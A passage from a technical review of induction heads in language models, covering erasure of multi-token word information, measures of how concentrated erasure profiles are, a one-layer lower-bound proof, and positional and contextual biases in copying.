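The erasure effect seems to conflict with the minimal induction circuit. In "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs", the induction head finds "ley" because a previous-token head has copied information about "urs" to that position. But "ley" ends a multi-token word, and probes have trouble identifying the previous token at such positions.

But a failed probe shows only that one linear classifier, trained on all kinds of tokens, can't recover the mark. An induction head only has to give "ley" a higher attention score than other positions, and it might do that by matching "Durs" with a representation of the whole name, without identifying "urs" among 32,000 tokens. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the information is almost certainly still there in principle, but not that the rest of the model can extract it.

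Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, used the model itself to decode its hidden states. They took the state at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it into a new prompt to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the complete word 64% of the time. It succeeded for 77.4% of words when states from any layer were counted. Layers 5 to 7 fall within the range where the erasure score measures the loss of token information, so the model could still write out many words from states in which linear probes struggle to find the separate tokens.

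The model might have recognised the word and produced its spelling from memory, without finding the separate tokens in the state. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) provide evidence for this in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They trained a vector that prompts a model to write out a name from its last token's state alone. Models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a test set exactly. When the researchers trained the vector on arbitrary three-token sequences instead, Microsoft's Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them. Success also depended more on how common a name was in a large training dataset than on how many tokens it had.

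Also giving Phi-2 the original text raised its success with names from 64% to 93%. The separate tokens are still available at their own positions, so keeping a copy of each one at the end of the word is largely unnecessary.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took states at the ends of words in Llama-2-7B and applied the matrices that determine what the top 80 token-copying heads would copy from them. In the resulting vectors, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" was closest to "dancing". Spelling changes like this usually worked better with these vectors than with the original states, so these heads can extract some information about spelling from the end of a word. But the test looked for the nearest whole word, not for each token, and it used the matrices that copy information rather than those that direct attention, so it is still unknown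 whether an induction head can use the mark of "urs" at "ley".

### Word assembly in other models

Feucht and colleagues probed only two Llama models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) is the closest test on a wider range of models, but it studied how models assemble words, not whether information about the separate tokens becomes unreadable. Busigin and Pinter split words that are normally one token in two, then compared the late-layer state at the second piece with the state for the intact word. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

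They then moved internal states from successful splits into failed ones. When the two words shared their second piece, as these do, replacing the attention output in the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the other word. When the words shared their first piece, the same replacement closed only 1% of the gap, but replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the second, and the feed-forward block combines the two.

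Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. Assembly took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, the usual kind today, and 5 to 10 in models with a learned vector for each position. The end of a word therefore probably represents the whole word in many models. However, all the words they tested also exist as single tokens, so the results may not apply to words that a tokenizer always splits.

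### Erasing by token and by word

Different routes can produce quite different erasure profiles. Suppose that "the windowpane" occurs once in a prompt that ends in "the", and the experimenter scores the prediction of "window". The table gives the rise in surprisal, in bits, for the idealised model from the earlier calculations, assuming that copying by word requires all three pieces and that either route is enough when both are available.

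| Intervention | Copies by token only | Copies by word only | Can use either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide "window" from all later positions | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Hide "p" | 0 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Hide "ane" | 0 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Hide the whole word | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stop only the query position attending to "window" | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop only the query position attending to "ane" | 0 | 15.5 | 0 |
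| Stop the query position attending to either | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

When the model copies only by word, the profile assigns 15.5 bits to each of the word's three pieces, for a total of 46.5 bits, although the whole word carries only 15.5. The profile shows three important positions, but the query position takes the word from only one of them. When the model can copy either by word or by token, the profile is the same as when it copies only by token. An absence of effects at "p" and "ane" is therefore not evidence that the model can't copy by word.

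Real effects at the later pieces may be smaller, because models can recover the original word from a damaged one. When Kaplan and colleagues added typos to single-token words, the state at the last piece still matched the correct word about 40% of the time in Llama-2-7B's best layer.

No published study seems to have compared the two kinds of erasure for induction. An experiment could go as follows.

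1. Plant a multi-token word once after a token A, surround it with random filler, and end the prompt with A. For the later pieces, extend the prompt with the correct pieces before them. Check that the tokenizer splits both copies of the word in the same way.

2. Score each piece separately. In a total for the whole word, "p" would matter even when the model copies only by token, because "p" is the source token for one prediction and the match token for the next. Subtract the score from a prompt without the earlier copy, since a model can often guess the end of a word from its beginning.

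3. Hide each piece from all later positions in turn, then hide the whole word. If the effects of the pieces add up to more than the effect of the whole word, the model needs several of them together.

4. Repeat with nonsense words. Kaplan and colleagues made theirs by shuffling pieces between real words while keeping typical endings at the end. If hiding "ane" affects the prediction of "window" but hiding the last piece of a nonsense word has no such effect, the model is probably using the whole word.

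5. Repeat with the token-copying heads disabled. If new effects appear at "p" and "ane", the model had a word route that the first profile concealed. Disabling 32 heads was enough to expose this route in Llama-2-7B, but the right number will vary between models.

6. Stop the query position attending to the first piece, the last piece and both, to find out where it gets the word.

Random strings contain few multi-token words, so the profiles recommended earlier mostly measure copying by token. On ordinary text, an experimenter should report effects by word as well as by token, because copying by word and copying by token could produce the same profile.

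## Whether the information is uniform or concentrated

An erasure profile, by token or by word, is a list of numbers. Before calling it uniform or concentrated, an experimenter has to choose how to summarise the list and whether it should cover one prediction or the whole prompt. With an ideal induction model, switching from one prediction to the whole prompt alone changes the answer from 2 positions to almost 64.

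### Three summaries of a profile

Let $\delta_i$ be the effect of erasing position $i$, and let its share, $p_i$, be $\delta_i$ divided by the sum of the effects over all positions. The simplest summary is the top-$k$ share, the sum of the $k$ largest shares. The experimenter must choose $k$ in advance, and 2 is the natural choice for one match token and one source token.

The effective number of positions needs no such choice:

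$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of positions is 1 if one position has the whole effect and $n$ if $n$ positions share it equally. Ecologists use the same formula to count the species in a habitat, giving rare species less weight than common ones.

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 for a perfectly even profile and close to 1 when one of many positions has everything. With the effects sorted from smallest to largest, it is

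$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,\delta_{(i)}}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{(i)}}$$

If $m$ of $n$ positions share the effect equally, this comes to $1 - m/n$.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) checked fifteen measures of concentration against six desirable properties and found that only the Gini coefficient had all six. Two of those properties are drawbacks for prompts. The first is that adding empty entries to a list should raise its concentration score. Two important positions give a Gini coefficient of 0.97 in a prompt of 64 tokens and 0.998 in a prompt of 1,024, although the prediction depends on two tokens in both. The second is that joining two copies of a list should leave the score unchanged, although this doubles the number of important positions. The effective number stays at 2 when the prompt is longer and rises to 4 when the list is doubled, as a count of positions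 should.

### Negative effects and noise

All three summaries are valid only when no effect is negative. Suppose the match and source tokens have effects of 15.5 bits each, and erasing a third token improves the prediction by 6 bits. The signed total is 25 bits, so the top-two share is 124% and the Gini coefficient is 1.44, both meaningless. The effective number is undefined because its formula would take the logarithm of a negative share. Setting the negative effect to zero gives an effective number of 2. Using absolute values gives 2.8, but this combines positions that support the prediction with one that opposes it. Counting positive and negative effects separately gives 2 supporting positions and 1 opposing position.

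Noise distorts the summaries even when no token opposes the prediction. The table gives approximate averages for two idealised profiles of 64 positions, with negative effects set to zero. The noise figures are standard deviations.

| Profile | Effective number | Top-two share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positions at 15.5 bits, the rest at zero | 2 | 100% | 0.97 |
| The same, with noise of 0.1 bits | 3.1 | 93% | 0.95 |
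| The same, with noise of 0.5 bits | 7.3 | 71% | 0.88 |
| All positions at 1 bit | 64 | 3% | 0 |
| The same, with noise of 0.5 bits | 56 | 6% | 0.28 |

Noise makes a concentrated profile look more even. Of the three measures, the effective number is distorted most in this case, because many tiny shares add up in the entropy. Noise also makes an even profile look more concentrated, and the Gini coefficient then moves furthest from its true value relative to its range.

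Averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces noise of 3 bits per prompt to about 0.1 bits. The experimenter should average before setting negative effects to zero, because otherwise averaging can't remove the positive effects that noise creates in each prompt.

The choice of erasure method matters less than duplicates do. Random replacement gives the source token an extra 3.3 bits, but this lowers the effective number only from 2 to 1.99. If "A B" occurs twice, the leave-one-out effects are all zero and the shares are undefined, whereas Shapley values would give an effective number of 4.

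### Two positions or sixty-four

The central example is an idealised calculation for a prompt of 64 different random tokens followed by the same 64 again. An ideal induction model makes 63 predictions in the second copy. Each prediction depends equally on a match token and a source token in the first copy. The profile covers only the first copy, so it leaves out the query token.

For one prediction, two positions have a share of 1/2 each, and the effective number is 2.

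For the whole prompt, add up the 63 profiles. The first token of the string is a match token once and never a source token. The last is a source token once and never a match token. Each of the 62 tokens between them plays both roles, so it counts twice. The total is 126, which gives interior positions a share of 1/63 and the two ends a share of 1/126. The effective number is then

$$N = \exp\Big(\tfrac{62}{63}\ln 63 + \tfrac{1}{63}\ln 126\Big) = 63 \times 2^{1/63} \approx 63.7$$

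| Summary | One prediction | All 63 predictions added together |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 2 | 63.7 |
| Top-two share | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.97 | 0.015 |

Including the query tokens would change the effective numbers to 3 and about 120 out of 128, with the same contrast.

The two effective numbers have a ratio of 31.8. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio, about 5 bits, is the mutual information between the prediction the model is making and the position that matters. The position has about 6 bits of uncertainty if the prediction is unknown, and only 1 bit if it is known, which is the choice between the match token and the source token. A model that always used the same two positions would have a ratio of 1. Reporting both effective numbers therefore distinguishes a model that uses a different pair of positions for each prediction from one that uses the whole prompt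 every time.

### Why every position has to stay available

The profile for the whole prompt is flat because, until the query token arrives, nothing in a random string indicates which pair the model will need.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, used this fact to prove that one layer isn't enough unless it is very large. Their proof starts from a puzzle in which Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has a number from 1 to $k$. Bob must name the bit at that place in Alice's string. Alice can send him one message, but she doesn't know his number. If her messages were shorter than $k$ bits, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would fail on one of them if he needed a bit where they differ. Alice therefore has to send at least $k$ bits, although Bob uses only one.

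The puzzle can take the form of an induction prompt with three symbols, 0, 1 and ?:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Alice's bits are $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob puts ? before the bit he needs and 0 before all the others. The final ? is the query token, Bob's ? is the match token, and the bit he needs is the source token. Any model that performs induction on this prompt solves the puzzle.

In a one-layer transformer, what a token contributes to a head's output depends only on that token, its position and the query. Alice knows that the query is ?, so she can add up the contributions of all her bits without knowing where Bob put his ?. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the contributions of his own symbols and computes the model's answer. With $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision,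 her message has at most a constant times $hmp$ bits. It must have at least $k$, so

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

where $n = 2k + 1$ is the length of the prompt. In words, the size of the layer must grow at least in proportion to the length.

The argument does not hold for two layers, because the first layer can copy Bob's ? into the position of the bit after it, as a previous-token head does, and Alice can then no longer compute her contributions alone. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can perform induction with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, if there are no more distinct symbols than positions.

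The proof requires the right answer on every prompt, but allowing some mistakes wouldn't help much. If Alice's bits are random and Bob is right 90% of the time, her message must contain an average of at least 0.53 bits of information about each one, or $0.53k$ bits in total.

The task is hard for one layer because A and B are separate tokens. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) derives a similar bound for dictionary lookup when each entry's key and value occupy consecutive positions. Lookup is easier if the prompt is a plain list and the query specifies a position in it. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) states that one layer of ordinary attention can then find the answer with a size that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the list's length.

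Recurrent models fail even on the plain list unless they are large. They read tokens in order and compress them into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps the keys and values of every position. The same paper proves that a recurrent model can't look up every entry in a list of $n$ if its states hold fewer than $n \log n$ bits in total. In the 64-token example, a state that could answer every query would need about 1,000 bits, while each prediction uses 15.6 bits.

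These proofs explain why a model must keep the whole prompt available, but they don't require it to use all positions equally well.

### Two kinds of unevenness

Real models are uneven in two ways. A model may copy B more readily when "A B" comes near the start or end of the prompt. The tokens around the pair can also affect the prediction, since a model may give some probability to the token two places after A, or use the tokens before A to decide what to copy.

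Pooling the two kinds of result could create a false effect. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 random words and then repeated the word from the middle of the list. The models often gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it, which is also in the middle. Averaging this profile with profiles from studies of location would make models seem to retrieve best from the middle of a prompt, even though this experiment tested no other location. But aligning every prompt on the pair before averaging hides any effect of location, as Luick's averaged profile did.

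Most of the experiments on unevenness also measure which earlier token the model predicts or attends to, whereas an erasure profile measures which tokens the prediction depends on. The match token gets almost no credit in these experiments, because a model performing induction doesn't predict it.

### Where the pair sits

*Beyond Semantics* by Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) is the broadest test of where the information is located. They tested four transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and three recurrent models. Two of these, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, are state-space models, a type of recurrent network. The third, RecurrentGemma, also has attention layers that cover nearby tokens, so its results don't show what a model can do without attention.

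In the first experiment, one token A occurred 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 times, with 10 random tokens after each occurrence, and the prompt ended with another A. The researchers measured the probability of each token that had followed an A, averaged over 5,000 prompts. All seven models gave these tokens more probability than their neighbours, but the amount depended on location:

- Mistral gave more to later continuations, a recency effect.
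- Falcon-Mamba gave more to earlier ones, a primacy effect.
- RecurrentGemma favoured both ends.
- Gemma favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many.

No pattern consistently separated transformers from recurrent models. The probabilities were also small. With three repetitions, the plots show a maximum of roughly 0.15 in Gemma and RecurrentGemma but only about 0.003 in Llama, while a model that divided all its probability evenly among the three continuations would give each about 0.33. Because the continuations competed for probability, a low value for an early one could mean that the model failed to retrieve it, or that the model retrieved it but favored a later one. Testing a single pair at different positions in otherwise random text would separate these explanations.

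In the second experiment, the prompt contained five three-token episodes, with 200 random tokens between episodes. Each episode consisted of a unique context token, the shared token A and a unique target. The prompt ended with one of the context tokens followed by A, so the model could use the context token to choose the right target. Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and RecurrentGemma usually gave the right target a higher probability than any other token in the prompt, but Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for episodes near the end.

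The paper's detailed results show two patterns, neither with its low point in the middle episodes. This gives little support to the abstract's claim that retrieval is reliably weakest there, which would match the "lost in the middle" effect known from longer documents. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma showed recency, generally doing best on late episodes and worse on early ones. Falcon-Mamba showed primacy, with a highest probability in the plots of about 0.01 for the first episode and about 0.002 for each of the others.

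Bajaj and colleagues also disabled 1, 10, 50 or 100 of the top induction heads in each transformer. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the average probability of the continuations fell further than when they disabled the same number of random heads. The largest difference was in Llama, where disabling 100 induction heads lowered the probability by about 0.0002 from roughly 0.001. In Mistral it fell by only about 0.00006, around 2% of its starting value. The paper's conclusion that induction heads are critical is stronger than this evidence supports. The averages also cover all repetitions, so we can't tell from them whether induction heads cause the preference for early or late pairs.

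Mamba and Falcon-Mamba have no attention heads, so the researchers disabled channels in all three recurrent models, choosing those whose activity had the highest estimated influence on the correct prediction. Removing the top 5% of channels cut the average probability by 68% to 98%, compared with 6% to 43% for random channels. Removing 1% gave inconsistent results, and in two of the three models, removing random channels had a larger effect.

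Experiments with smaller models suggest that recency may come from the positional encoding. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and measured how its induction heads scored positions more than 50 tokens from the match. The attention score rose by about 0.003 per token towards the end of the string. Over 400 tokens, that is a rise of 1.2, which multiplies an attention weight by about three. Doubling the strength of the model's positional encoding increased the slope to 0.005, and training without positional encoding reduced it to zero.

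Position can affect attention even without positional encoding. The post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tested a two-layer model on short prompts of the form "A B ... A C ... A", averaging over 2,000 samples. The model gave B and C about equal probability until "A C" came within about four tokens of the end, when the probability of C rose and that of B stayed about the same. The induction head still favoured recent tokens after the experimenter removed the positional encoding. The post suggests this is because most first-layer heads average over all earlier tokens. An average of 50 unrelated vectors is about a fifth as long as an average of two, so the length of these heads' output indicates how far along the prompt a position is.

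Induction heads in the same layer can also differ in where they attend. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and looked at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another about equally to all of them. Strong location preferences in individual heads can therefore partly cancel in the model's output.

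A location bias of this size would barely change the effective number. If the effects of 64 positions rose steadily from 1 bit to 3 bits, the effective number would still be about 61, while the Gini coefficient would be 0.17. An experimenter looking for primacy or recency should plot the effect at each position rather than rely on either summary.

### Tokens around the pair

Around the pair, the output is much more concentrated than the attention. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found that induction heads in GPT-2 small gave higher attention scores within two positions of the match token than four or more positions away, and higher scores after it than before it. Similarly, people who recall one word from a list tend to recall its neighbours next, especially those that came after it.

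Mistry and colleagues measured the width of this neighbourhood in heads they had selected because their attention peaked just after the match token, so the peak itself isn't a finding. In most of these heads, the extra attention fell to about a third of its peak over 2 to 4 tokens. They then gave the models 500 random tokens followed by a repeat of the middle one. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had followed its first occurrence rose roughly tenfold. Disabling the 5% or so of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated the effect.

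The same test gives a less clear result in larger models. The table shows the probability that four base models assigned to the source token in the 500-word test from *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, averaged over 5,000 orderings of the words.

| Base model | No heads disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0093 |
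| Mistral-7B | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0713 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |

Only Gemma gave the source token a probability above 0.002, which is what each of the 500 words would get if a model guessed evenly among them. Qwen's probabilities still peaked at the source token, but Mistral's peaked at the repeated word itself, and Llama's were nearly flat. In versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma trained further to follow instructions, the probabilities all peaked at the source token.

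Disabling induction heads lowered the probability in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, but the random-head control is hard to interpret. Disabling random heads raised Llama's probability ninefold, which may mean that other heads normally counteract this kind of copying. It lowered Gemma's probability nearly as much as disabling induction heads did, so the Gemma results don't show that induction heads matter more than others.

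These models can still be good at induction despite the low probabilities. In another test, Bajaj and colleagues showed the models lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then a new list to copy. The instruction-tuned Llama recalled the next letter with a probability of 0.98, which fell to 0.28 with 50 induction heads disabled and 0.90 with 50 random heads disabled. The copying task provides examples and several matching tokens, while the 500-word test provides one repeated word. Attention in Mistral-7B also rises with the length of the match, so a profile from prompts with one matching token may greatly understate how strongly a model uses induction on longer repeats.

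### Choosing among several continuations

When different tokens have followed A earlier in the prompt, the tokens before A can determine which one the model copies. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They put eight random tokens in four different orders, repeated each order eight times and shuffled the resulting blocks. Every token had several possible successors, so the model had to identify which order the current block followed.

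All three models learned to predict the sequences. Some induction heads in later layers attended to successors from blocks with the same order, while others in earlier layers attended to successors from any block. Disabling all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely impaired the largest model. Disabling an equal number of other heads had little effect.

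The later heads depend on other heads to identify the context. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers disabled one head that attends to the previous position. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all ability to pick those from the right kind of block. If the disabled head had supplied only the identity of the previous token, the induction head should have had trouble finding successors at all. Saanum and colleagues suggest that heads like this pass information forward one position at a time over several layers, so the state at one position can describe a longer stretch of text.

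Another test used 16 ordinary sentences, each with its examples in two orders. One described visits to San Antonio and San Francisco, mentioned the Alamo again and ended with "San". A later induction head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to both cities. This test measured attention in selected heads, not their effect on the prediction. The clue was the meaning of the sentence, not a matching token just before "San", so the test may involve a different mechanism from the one in the random sequences.

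An erasure profile in bits can understate the importance of these context tokens. In the idealised prompt "X A B ... Y A C ... X A", suppose the model copies B with a probability of 0.9 because both X and A match. Replacing the first X leaves B and C equally well matched, so B's probability falls to 0.45 and its surprisal rises by 1 bit. Replacing either the A before B or B itself makes the model copy something else and raises the surprisal by 18.8 bits. These three effects give an effective number of 2.2, only slightly more than for a plain pair, even though the model has no basis for choosing B over C without the first X. For prompts with competing continuations, the logit difference between B and C is a better score for finding the tokens that decide between them.
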